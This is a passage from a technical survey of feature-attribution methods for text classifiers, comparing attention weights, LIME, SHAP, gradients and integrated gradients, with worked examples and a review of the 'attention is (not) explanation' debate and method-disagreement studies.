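| Effect of the token, by deletion | −0.45 | 0.73 | −0.37 |

The last row compares the original score with the score after deleting a token and rescaling the remaining attention weights to sum to 1. Deleting the first token leaves weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the score rises from 0.3 to 0.75. The token's presence had therefore lowered the score by 0.45. In general, the effect is

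αₜ (wₜ − f) / (1 − αₜ)

The first token affects the score only by taking attention from the other two. Its push is zero, but it has 60% of the attention, which draws the average towards zero. Attention ranks it first, the LIME formula gives it zero, and deletion gives it −0.45, a larger negative effect than the third token's. The LIME value means that the token contributes no more than a placeholder with a push of zero, and the deletion value means that the score would be higher if the token were absent.

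The LIME row is only illustrative because its formula is for long inputs. Here three tokens share all the attention, so replacing one can greatly change the others' weights. A real LIME run's coefficients would depend on how much attention the placeholder receives. If the placeholder had an attention logit of 0, then with LIME's default bandwidth, many samples and no penalty, the coefficients would settle at about −0.06, 0.97 and −0.29. If the placeholder received the same attention as each word it replaced, the coefficients would be 0, 0.60 and −0.30.

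Gradient × input is close to deletion in this example, but that depends on the attention logits. Subtracting ln 6 from all three logits leaves the attention weights, the score and every deletion effect unchanged. Yet gradient × input becomes 0, +0.25 and +0.29, so the third token now appears to support a positive verdict. The third token's attention logit is now negative, so slightly enlarging its embedding makes its push more negative but also reduces its attention, and the loss of attention has the larger effect. The token's gradient × input value correctly describes this small change, but has the opposite sign to its deletion effect.

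### When the gradient is nearly zero

When a function's output levels off, which is known as saturation, its gradient can be close to zero. The output of f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.993 at x = 1, where the gradient is 5e^(−5), or 0.034. Since x is 1, gradient × input is also 0.034. By either score, the input appears to matter little, although it accounts for the entire rise from zero.

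Integrated gradients solves this problem by adding up gradients along the way from a baseline to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score for coordinate i of an input x, with baseline x′, as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

As a goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + a(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the change from baseline to input. A token's score is the sum of the scores for its embedding coordinates. For the saturated function with a baseline of 0, the score is 0.993, which is the full change in the output.

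Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output. It holds only approximately in practice because software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. For the saturated function, sampling the gradient at the end of each step gives 0.874 with 20 steps, 0.944 with 50 and 0.985 with 300. More complicated networks may need more steps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports using 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

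On the original three-token example, integrated gradients with an all-zero embedding baseline and a fixed query gives scores of about −0.08, 0.98 and −0.60. These add up to the classifier's score of 0.3, while the gradient × input scores add up to 0.54. The third token's score is twice its gradient × input score because the attention weights change along the path from the baseline to the input. Near the baseline, the attention logits are close to zero, so each token gets about a third of the attention. The third token's large negative push therefore counts for more there than in the actual input, where the token's weight is only 0.1.

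The scores also depend on the path. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, for a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 and the second number 0. The Shapley method behind SHAP changes one number at a time, averages over both orders and gives each number 0.5. This equal split is also reasonable, because the output reaches 1 only when both numbers have changed. The paper calls preferring one answer over the other somewhat subjective.

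### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a natural baseline for image models because it is a valid input with nothing in it, but text has no obvious equivalent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the all-zero embedding by arguing that training tends to make the embeddings of unimportant words small, so zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. This argument is about the size of the embedding and doesn't address how the network responds to it. In the three-token example, a token with an all-zero embedding has an attention logit of 0, so it still gets a positive attention weight and reduces the weights of the other tokens.

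The baseline also determines what the scores add up to. If a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.9 for "positive" and gives the baseline 0.5, the scores add up to 0.4. If it gives the baseline 0.1, they add up to 0.8. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, therefore look for a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the prediction.

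They studied a model based on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. They compared four baselines: all zeros, the embedding of the mask token, the embedding of the padding token, and the mean of all the model's token embeddings. Each baseline left the special tokens at the start and end of the text unchanged, so those tokens always scored zero.

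The choice of baseline can determine whether a feature looks important. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, show this with simulated data in which the outcome is the sum of several variables' effects plus noise. One variable, whose mean is 2, adds its own value to the outcome. The plain gradient gives it a score of about 1 in every case because the outcome rises by 1 when the variable does. Integrated gradients gives it about 2 on average with a baseline of zero, but the scores centre on zero when the baseline is the variable's mean, because a typical case does not differ from that baseline. Koenen and Wright attribute much of the disagreement between methods to such differences in what the methods measure.

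The mask token is a sensible baseline for models trained to fill in masked words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a language model whose training included masked tokens throughout, so the model has learned to treat a mask as missing information. Models trained only to predict the next token have no such baseline, because all-zero and padding embeddings are off-distribution inputs that they have not learned to treat as missing information.

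*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports poor results from integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline on large language models. The scores were concentrated on the first few tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. The paper attributes this to attention sinks, which are early tokens that get a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. A user who saw these scores in a heat map could easily mistake an effect of position for evidence about the words.

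Even with a familiar baseline such as the mask token, the path includes unfamiliar points, because a point halfway between the embeddings of the mask token and "terrible" usually corresponds to no token. Discretized integrated gradients follows a curved path that stays closer to the embeddings of real words. Aghababaei and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it is slow and because earlier work found no consistent improvement on RoBERTa. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding and leaves the rest of the text intact. This keeps each path closer to the actual text, but the scores no longer add up to the change in output.

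No baseline is neutral for every purpose, so Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the baseline along with the scores. Computing the scores with two reasonable baselines is also a useful check. If a score changes sign between them, its sign is no more reliable than that of a LIME coefficient that changes sign with the bandwidth.

### What may change in deeper classifiers

A one-layer model is much simpler than BERT, which has twelve layers. Lopardo and colleagues left out the non-linear steps between layers and the skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They say skip connections would be easy to include but extra layers are harder, because the approximation errors in the LIME formula could grow from one layer to the next. In a deeper model, each position also mixes information from several tokens before the later layers, so the product of attention weight and push can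 no longer be attributed to one word.

They also trained a classifier with six layers of six heads each, which reached 82.22% accuracy on the IMDb reviews. For one negative review, they compared LIME's coefficients with the average attention weights in the first layer. The correlation was −0.424, and they attribute the negative sign to the review being negative. Using the absolute values of LIME's coefficients raised the correlation to 0.672. They interpret this as a significant relationship, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one review and one layer, and a correlation of 0.672 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

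In BERT, tracing importance back through the attention weights can make an explanation worse. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. One version treats the attention weights as constants and passes the score back only through the values. In the one-layer classifier, this would give each token αₜ wₜ, its attention weight multiplied by its push. The other version also passes the score back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

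You et al. compared how well the two versions agreed with leave-one-out on BERT classifiers for film reviews. The version with constant attention weights agreed better, and treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the softmax rule fails partly because it relies on a linear approximation, which can miss the large effect of removing a whole word. Their softmax rule also multiplies by the attention logit, as gradient × input does, so its scores can change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

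The comparison does not isolate the softmax, because the two versions also differ in how they divide credit between attention weights and values. You et al. show that the scores from this second rule depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies the first two numbers first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies the last two first. Setting any one number to zero makes the product zero in either order. Plain gradients and integrated gradients do not have this fault, since they depend only on the function the network computes.

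Raw attention weights also did notably worse than SHAP and gradient-based methods in the text classification tests of *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025). In the paper's preliminary analysis of selected sentences, the raw weights correlated weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values, which measure the joint effect of pairs of tokens. The gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated better, across more layers and heads. In the one-layer classifier with one head, that gradient is the push wₜ, which raw attention weights leave out.

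## Attention weights checked against gradients and word removal

The best-known cross-check of attention weights began with recurrent classifiers, which were common before BERT. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, each time updating a list of numbers called the hidden state. Most of these experiments used a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads the text in both directions, so the hidden state at each position can contain information from the whole text. An attention layer averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

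Researchers often displayed attention weights as heat maps and treated the highlighted words as reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They argued that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should rank words in much the same order as other importance measures, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

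### Three rankings of the same words

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs on seven binary classification tasks, question answering, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They ranked the words of each test text by attention weight, by leave-one-out and by the size of gradient × input, holding the attention weights fixed while computing the gradient. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

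The table gives the average τ for texts in each of a task's two categories. The last column is for a simpler classifier that processes each word separately before averaging.

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradients | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simpler classifier: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
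| Tweets about drug reactions | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.29, 0.40 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| World or business news | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

The BiLSTM correlations are positive but modest. They are statistically significant in every hospital note, mainly because the notes average about 2,000 words, which is enough to detect even a weak correlation.

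Most words in a text barely affect the prediction, so their importance ranking is close to random, which lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but doubted that it explained the low correlations between attention and the other two methods. The same noise should affect the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet that correlation was higher than either method's correlation with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Correlations were also higher in the simpler classifier, which suggested that the BiLSTM was the cause, because it mixes information between words before the attention layer.

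However, the scores agree in the simpler classifier partly because it processes each word separately, which makes the word's attention weight a factor in the other two scores. In the one-layer classifier of Lopardo and colleagues, for example, gradient × input with fixed attention is the attention weight multiplied by the push. The last column therefore shows that the BiLSTM weakens a link between the scores, but it doesn't show that attention explained the simpler classifier well.

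### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace then altered the attention weights inside the trained classifiers and left the hidden states unchanged. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in output. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They measured the difference between sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69.

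In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a high attention weight, and the classifier's output was 0.01, where 1 is positive. The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead and produced the same output. Shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. Across the datasets, the search often found weights close to the maximum distance from the originals that barely changed the output, even when one word originally had a very high weight. The main exception was hospital notes that the classifier labelled as showing diabetes. In those notes, a few words probably indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

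These experiments show that the prediction did not depend on that particular set of weights, but "waste" may still have been important. The output depends on a weighted average of the hidden states, so if every hidden state lowers it by the same amount, every set of weights gives the same result. A BiLSTM can cause this by copying the effect of "waste" into the hidden states of the surrounding words. Testing whether "waste" mattered would require deleting it from the review and running the whole classifier again.

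### Removing weights from the top

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard, asking only whether attention weights identify the most important hidden states, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and recomputed the output. Their classifiers assigned questions from Yahoo Answers to ten topics and predicted ratings from reviews on IMDb, Amazon and Yelp.

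In one design, the last attention layer averaged sentences instead of words. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences' weights were usually close. But removing the top sentence changed the predicted category in only about 9% to 14% of documents. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain enough information for the same prediction, so the prediction can stay the same when one is removed. In the earlier example, "superb" and "moving" each had a leave-one-out score of zero for the same reason.

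They therefore removed items in order of importance until the predicted category changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. They compared the attention order with a random order and with an order based on the gradient of the predicted category's probability with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words), the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention for over half of the test documents. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention still often needed fewer removals than a random order.

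Part of the gradient's advantage comes from its sign. Its ranking starts with items that raise the probability of the predicted category, while a high attention weight may belong to an item that lowers it. Removing such an item raises that probability. The test therefore penalizes attention weights for not showing the direction of an item's effect, which they don't measure, although a reader of a heat map can just as easily assume that a high weight supports the prediction.

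With recurrent encoders, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a large share of the items, including many with tiny weights. They had to remove fewer with encoders that mixed only neighbouring words, and fewest with no encoder. In the models with no encoder, attention generally ranked items at least as well as the gradient did. This supports Jain and Wallace's explanation of their own results.

### The reply

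Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the use of altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, and its other layers learn to work with those weights. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights directly, separately for each text. They had not shown that any single trained classifier would produce the replacements, so Wiegreffe and Pinter denied that the replacements explained the original model as well as its own weights did.

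They also rejected the idea that an explanation must be the only possible one. The average IMDb review in this dataset has 179 words, and the classifier reduces their weighted hidden states to one number. Many sets of weights will give nearly the same number, especially if someone can choose a new set for every review. The existence of another set does not make the original one false or meaningless.

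They also objected that some tasks hardly needed attention. They retrained the classifiers with equal attention weights for all positions and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on baseball and hockey posts. They dropped both tasks from their later tests. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. The sports posts had also produced the weakest correlations in the first study, so those correlations are weak evidence about classifiers that need attention. But correlations were modest on the diabetes task too, where attention did help.

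Jain and Wallace had also not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different random seeds. On film-review sentences, the models produced similar attention weights. On hospital notes for patients without diabetes, the weights varied considerably, so it was less surprising that the adversarial search had found large differences there.

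They then trained an adversary, a new classifier that had to reproduce the original's predictions across the whole training set while making its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On IMDb, one such classifier had an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention weights had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original weights. For one review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", the earlier search had put all the attention on one arbitrary word, but the trained adversary still spread it over several.

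Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the first study had considerably exaggerated how easily attention could change. Their full results are more mixed, since very different attention barely lowered the F1 score on IMDb but lowered it substantially on diabetes. Another adversary for IMDb reached a JSD of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 score of 0.905. For diabetes, reaching a JSD of 0.646 reduced the F1 score to 0.690.

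Their last test checked whether the attention weights contained useful information. They trained a simple network that processed each word separately and combined the results using fixed weights from another source. If the weights marked useful words, the simple network should predict better.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
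| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network got better F1 scores with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. On both film-review tasks, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take these results as evidence that ordinary training produces meaningful attention, which an adversary cannot easily replace.

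The test shows that the weights tend to mark words that are useful for the task, but not that the LSTM relied on those words for a given prediction, as faithfulness requires. A model can use words that its attention doesn't mark, since the adversary predicted accurately even though its attention weights were a poor guide to useful words. Pruthi and colleagues similarly trained classifiers whose attention concealed their reliance on gender.

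Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their adversarial models should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They defend the more limited use of attention as a plausible explanation, and they provide tests of whether a particular model's attention weights are informative. Their reply does not overturn the finding that attention weights correlate only weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores.

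### Raising agreement by changing the classifier

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, investigated why shuffling the weights made so little difference. They measured how closely a text's hidden states point in the same direction by averaging the cosine similarity between each state and the mean of all the states. The average was between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, depending on the dataset, and between 0.02 and 0.30 for random directions. When hidden states are nearly alike, any weighted average of them is nearly the same, so the attention weights have little effect.

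They then trained a "diversity" LSTM with an added penalty for similar hidden states. On the SST sentences, the similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.20. The correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and that between attention and integrated gradients rose from 0.62 to 0.79. Shuffling the attention weights also changed the output much more than before. Attention and gradients were computed the same way in both models, so the rise in agreement came from the change to the classifier.

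The penalty did not always help. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, it reduced the similarity of hidden states from 0.56 to 0.12, but the correlation of attention with gradients fell from 0.58 to 0.51, and with integrated gradients from 0.38 to 0.26. On SST, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%, about the same as a network that processed words separately, so the modified LSTM may have gained agreement on SST partly by using less context. On Yelp reviews, the modified LSTM kept most of its advantage over the simpler network, and agreement with gradients still rose from 0.55 to 0.79.

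These correlations look much higher than those in the first study, partly because Mohankumar and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves. A few words with large scores can therefore dominate it, while Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. For baseball and hockey posts, the ordinary LSTM's attention weights had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 with gradients, compared with the τ values of 0.08 and 0.13 that Jain and Wallace reported. The models were not identical, but much of this gap probably comes from the many unimportant words whose order affects only τ.

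Mohankumar and colleagues were promoting their own modified LSTM, and some of their evidence concerns plausibility. On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM gave punctuation 28.6% of its attention, although punctuation made up only 11% of the tokens. The modified LSTM gave it 3.1%, and annotators preferred its heat maps in 72.3% of cases. These results don't help someone who must explain an ordinary LSTM already in use, because the preferred heat maps come from a different classifier.

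### What a low correlation proves

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) questioned whether agreement should be used as a test at all. A low correlation between attention and gradients counts against attention only if the gradients are known to be right. Jain and Wallace had said that their comparison measures were not "ground truth", but later papers presented higher agreement as evidence of a better explanation.

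Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, two versions of SHAP, and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal values for a text with those for a baseline and passes the differences back to the words. They explained the predictions of a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 500 test texts from each of five datasets. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from successive layers into one score per token.

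| Average Kendall's τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Among the other methods | 0.43 | 0.11 |

The averages leave out pairs in which one method is built on the other. Attention is the outlier in the BiLSTM, but in DistilBERT the other methods agree even less with one another than with attention. Nearly all of them would fail the standard used against attention. For IMDb reviews, the correlation between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.65 in the BiLSTM but only 0.11 in DistilBERT. One of the first study's main arguments, that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than with attention, may therefore not apply to transformers.

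Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) added an example of how τ can mislead in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. For one film-review sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" and the heat maps looked broadly similar, yet the average τ was 0.01. They also doubt that every prediction has a single correct ranking of words. For example, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is unclear which should rank higher.

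The objection is sound against the general claim that a method is unfaithful because it disagrees with another, but it is weaker against specific claims. Someone who reads a heat map as showing which words would change the output if removed is predicting leave-one-out results. Leave-one-out is by definition the correct measurement for that claim, and the low correlations in the BiLSTMs are direct evidence against it. They do not refute other claims, such as that attention shows where the final layer took its information from. The objection also does not apply to Serrano and Smith's removal tests, because they judge each ranking by how the prediction changes and treat no other ranking as correct.

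When two methods estimate the same quantity, disagreement also shows that at least one is wrong. The two versions of SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their correlation was only 0.04 for DistilBERT on SST sentences. Unless most words had nearly tied scores, at least one version was a poor approximation. Neely and colleagues conclude only that the two are not interchangeable, which is more cautious than necessary here. Sampling noise may explain part of the disagreement with LIME, since Neely and colleagues used only 1,000 samples, which is too few for film reviews according to Burger and colleagues' measurements.

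The 2021 paper recommends diagnostic tests instead of agreement, except when the correct ranking is known. The 2022 paper also suggests having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. This may help in choosing a display for users, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Attention as a baseline for newer methods

More recent work often includes attention as a baseline for a new method. In *Contrast-CAT*, Han, Lee and Lee (2025) compared a new attribution method for transformer classifiers with eleven others, five of them based on attention. They removed the highest-scoring tokens from Amazon, Yelp, SST and IMDb reviews and measured how far BERT's probability for the predicted category fell.

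Contrast-CAT takes each token's internal values at each layer and subtracts those of a reference text that the classifier scores very low for the category. It multiplies the difference by the gradient and by the token's average attention weight, then sums the results over all layers. Han and colleagues report that it beat the best competing method on every dataset. On their two measures of the effect of removing the top tokens, its scores were on average 1.30 and 2.25 times as good.

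Contrast-CAT's reported advantage over attention rollout may come partly from choosing score maps that do well on the test. Contrast-CAT computes up to 30 maps for a text, one per reference, and removes the highest-scoring tokens of each map to see how far the probability falls. It then averages only the maps with the largest falls. The evaluation removes tokens from the same text in much the same way, and attention rollout has no such selection step.

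The competitors' ranking is better evidence about attention. TIS and AttCAT, two methods from other teams that also use the network's internal values, came second and third in the removal test. None of the five attention methods reached the top three, which fits the poor results for raw attention weights in the 2025 comparison with SHAP described earlier. But Contrast-CAT also uses attention weights as one of its factors, so they may still contain useful information.

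*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a language model on instructions that forbid a particular word and found that attention did not distinguish successful from failed responses. In the cases where most failures occurred, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both. These figures are averages over heads and layers, so opposite differences in individual heads could have cancelled out. The paper calls attention weights a "routing" signal, not a direct measure of how the model uses information.

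## A news classifier on which six methods disagree

Explanation methods that do not use attention weights can also conflict with each other. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six such methods and asked data scientists how often explanations of the same prediction conflict and what they do about it.

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. All 25 used methods such as LIME, SHAP or gradients at work, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The researchers recruited them through the companies' explainability groups and related mailing lists, so these figures are probably higher than they would be for data scientists in general.

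Most interviewees looked at only the five to ten features with the largest scores. They considered two explanations in conflict if these features differed, came in a different order or had different signs. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score in a loan decision. But 24 of the 25 said that score sizes were not comparable across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value are different quantities. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined six agreement measures that use ranks and signs but not sizes.

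### Six measures on one headline

Suppose a classifier labels the invented headline "Oil giant wins Olympic sponsorship" as business, and two methods explain the prediction as follows. Ranks are based on the absolute value of the score.

| Word | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | +0.08 | 3 | +0.9 | 1 |
| giant | +0.03 | 4 | +0.1 | 5 |
| wins | −0.01 | 5 | −0.2 | 4 |
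| Olympic | −0.12 | 2 | +0.5 | 2 |
| sponsorship | +0.20 | 1 | +0.4 | 3 |

Four of the measures use only the top k words of each explanation. The other two use any set of words that interests the user, which here is the whole headline. With k = 3, the results are:

| Measure | What it calculates | Words or pairs that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k words that are in both lists | "Oil", "Olympic", "sponsorship" | 1 |
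| Rank agreement | Share in both lists at the same rank | "Olympic" | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in both lists with the same sign | "Oil", "sponsorship" | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in both lists with the same rank and sign | None | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | All five words | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs in the same order | 6 of the 10 pairs | 0.6 |

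Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. The squared differences here add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Like Kendall's τ, Spearman's correlation ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, τ is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so an agreement of 0.6 corresponds to a τ of only 0.2, and unrelated rankings have an agreement of about 0.5.

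The same two explanations therefore agree perfectly on one measure and not at all on another. Feature agreement also depends on k. It is 0 with k = 1 because the top words differ, 0.5 with k = 2, and has to be 1 with k = 5 because both lists contain the whole headline.

Rank agreement is especially strict. Two lists of eleven words can share ten words and still have a rank agreement of 0, if one list has an extra word at the top that pushes every other word down a place and the last word off the list. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version, which gives each shared word a credit of 1 − (difference in rank)/k. These two lists would score 0.83 on it. On the data where they compared the two versions, the softer one showed more agreement.

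### The results for news articles

The news classifier was an LSTM trained on 120,000 texts from AG News, a collection with four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. It labelled 90.67% of the 7,600 test texts correctly. Krishna and colleagues used six methods to explain its prediction for each one. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values with a weighted regression much like LIME's. The other four were the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many copies of the input with random noise added.

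The value of k was 11, about a quarter of the average text length. Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Gradient-based methods tended to agree better with one another. For example, the plain gradient and gradient × input had a feature agreement of 0.61. LIME's average rank correlation with the other five methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

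The texts average about 44 words. Two random rankings of 44 words would share about a quarter of their top 11, so a feature agreement of 0.61 is well above chance. They would have the same word at a given rank only once in 44 times, which gives a rank agreement of about 0.02. A rank agreement just below 0.1 is therefore low but still several times chance. Krishna and colleagues describe such values as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which is true only if a word that moves by one place counts as a complete disagreement.

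Chance also complicates their finding that methods disagree more on text than on tabular data. One of their tabular datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features, and they compared the top five. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Rank correlation avoids this problem because it averages 0 for random rankings of any length. Sarpong and Commey summarize the whole study as a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the correlations varied widely, and LIME and KernelSHAP reached 0.90 on images.

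Methods can also agree on which features matter without agreeing on their order. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit risk model, ranking features over the whole dataset instead of for single predictions. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the τ for those eight was only 0.43, and LIME's top feature, home ownership, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. The overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the model had only 17 features. Two top tens chosen at random would share about six features on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time.

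### A different pattern on sentence pairs

*Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) reports a different ordering of the methods. The classifier was a DistilBERT model that predicts whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from e-SNLI and averaged 21 tokens. The methods included LIME, the plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that groups tokens to save computation.

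LIME and Partition SHAP agreed by far the most, especially on short lists of top tokens. Every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was among the pairs that agreed least. The plain gradient's agreement with LIME and Partition SHAP was in between. In the news experiment, by contrast, the plain gradient and gradient × input had agreed comparatively well.

The two experiments differed in classifier, task and version of SHAP, and any of these could have changed the pattern. They also chose the top words differently. Krishna and colleagues ranked words by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, so a strongly negative word could be near the top, whereas Kamp and colleagues took the tokens with the highest values. Under the second rule, "Olympic" in explanation A drops from second place to last, and A's feature agreement with B for the top three words falls from 1 to 0.67.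 That rule may have lowered the agreement between signed scores, such as gradient × input, and a plain gradient reported only as a size. It cannot be the whole explanation, because LIME's scores are signed too.

Kamp and colleagues also used their own measure, agreement@k. Each token gets a relevance equal to the share of methods that have it in their top k, and the measure is the average relevance of the tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods whose top-k lists share o tokens, this works out as

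agreement@k = k / (2k − o)

For the headline with k = 2, the lists share one word, so agreement@k is 2/3 and feature agreement is 1/2. For two methods, agreement@k is always at least 0.5, its value when the lists share no words. An agreement@k of 0.6 therefore indicates much less overlap than the feature agreement of 0.61 in the news experiment.

A fixed k selects the same number of tokens from short and long texts, although eleven words may be most of one text and a tenth of another. Kamp and colleagues let the number of top tokens vary with the text and the method. They select a token if its score is higher than both its neighbours' scores and the text's average. If a text's six tokens score 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.28, so the rule selects the second and fifth tokens. It skips the third token, which scores higher than the fifth, because the second token's score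 is higher still.

This rule avoids highlighting several words of one phrase, but it can also hide part of an expression that only makes sense as a whole. For example, it could never select both words of "not bad", since they are neighbours. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that isolated tokens may not match how people group words into phrases.

On average, the rule selected 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Human annotators had marked about four words per pair of sentences. The rule raised agreement mainly for gradient × input and integrated gradients, but the size of the gain depends on the fixed k used for comparison. For gradient × input, the gain was 0.10 over k = 1, 0.02 over k = 4, and zero over any k above 5. For integrated gradients, it was 0.01 over k = 4.

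Some of this gain probably comes from longer lists, since agreement@k rises with list length even for random rankings. For random rankings of 21 tokens, it is about 0.52 with one token per list and about 0.60 with seven. The results show that a poor choice of k can exaggerate disagreement, but not that choosing k to fit the text removes most of it.

### Why methods differ without an error

Two correctly computed explanations may describe different outputs. Suppose the business headline has logits of 3 for business, 2 for sports and 0 for the other two categories, and that deleting "Olympic" reduces the business logit to 2.5 and the sports logit to 0. The word then raises the business logit by 0.5, which is its score in explanation B. But the probability of business is 0.68 with the word and 0.80 without it, so its score in explanation A is −0.12. The signs differ because the word raises the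 sports logit by 2, more than it raises the business logit. If there were only two categories, the word's effect on the difference between their logits would always have the same sign as its effect on the probability.

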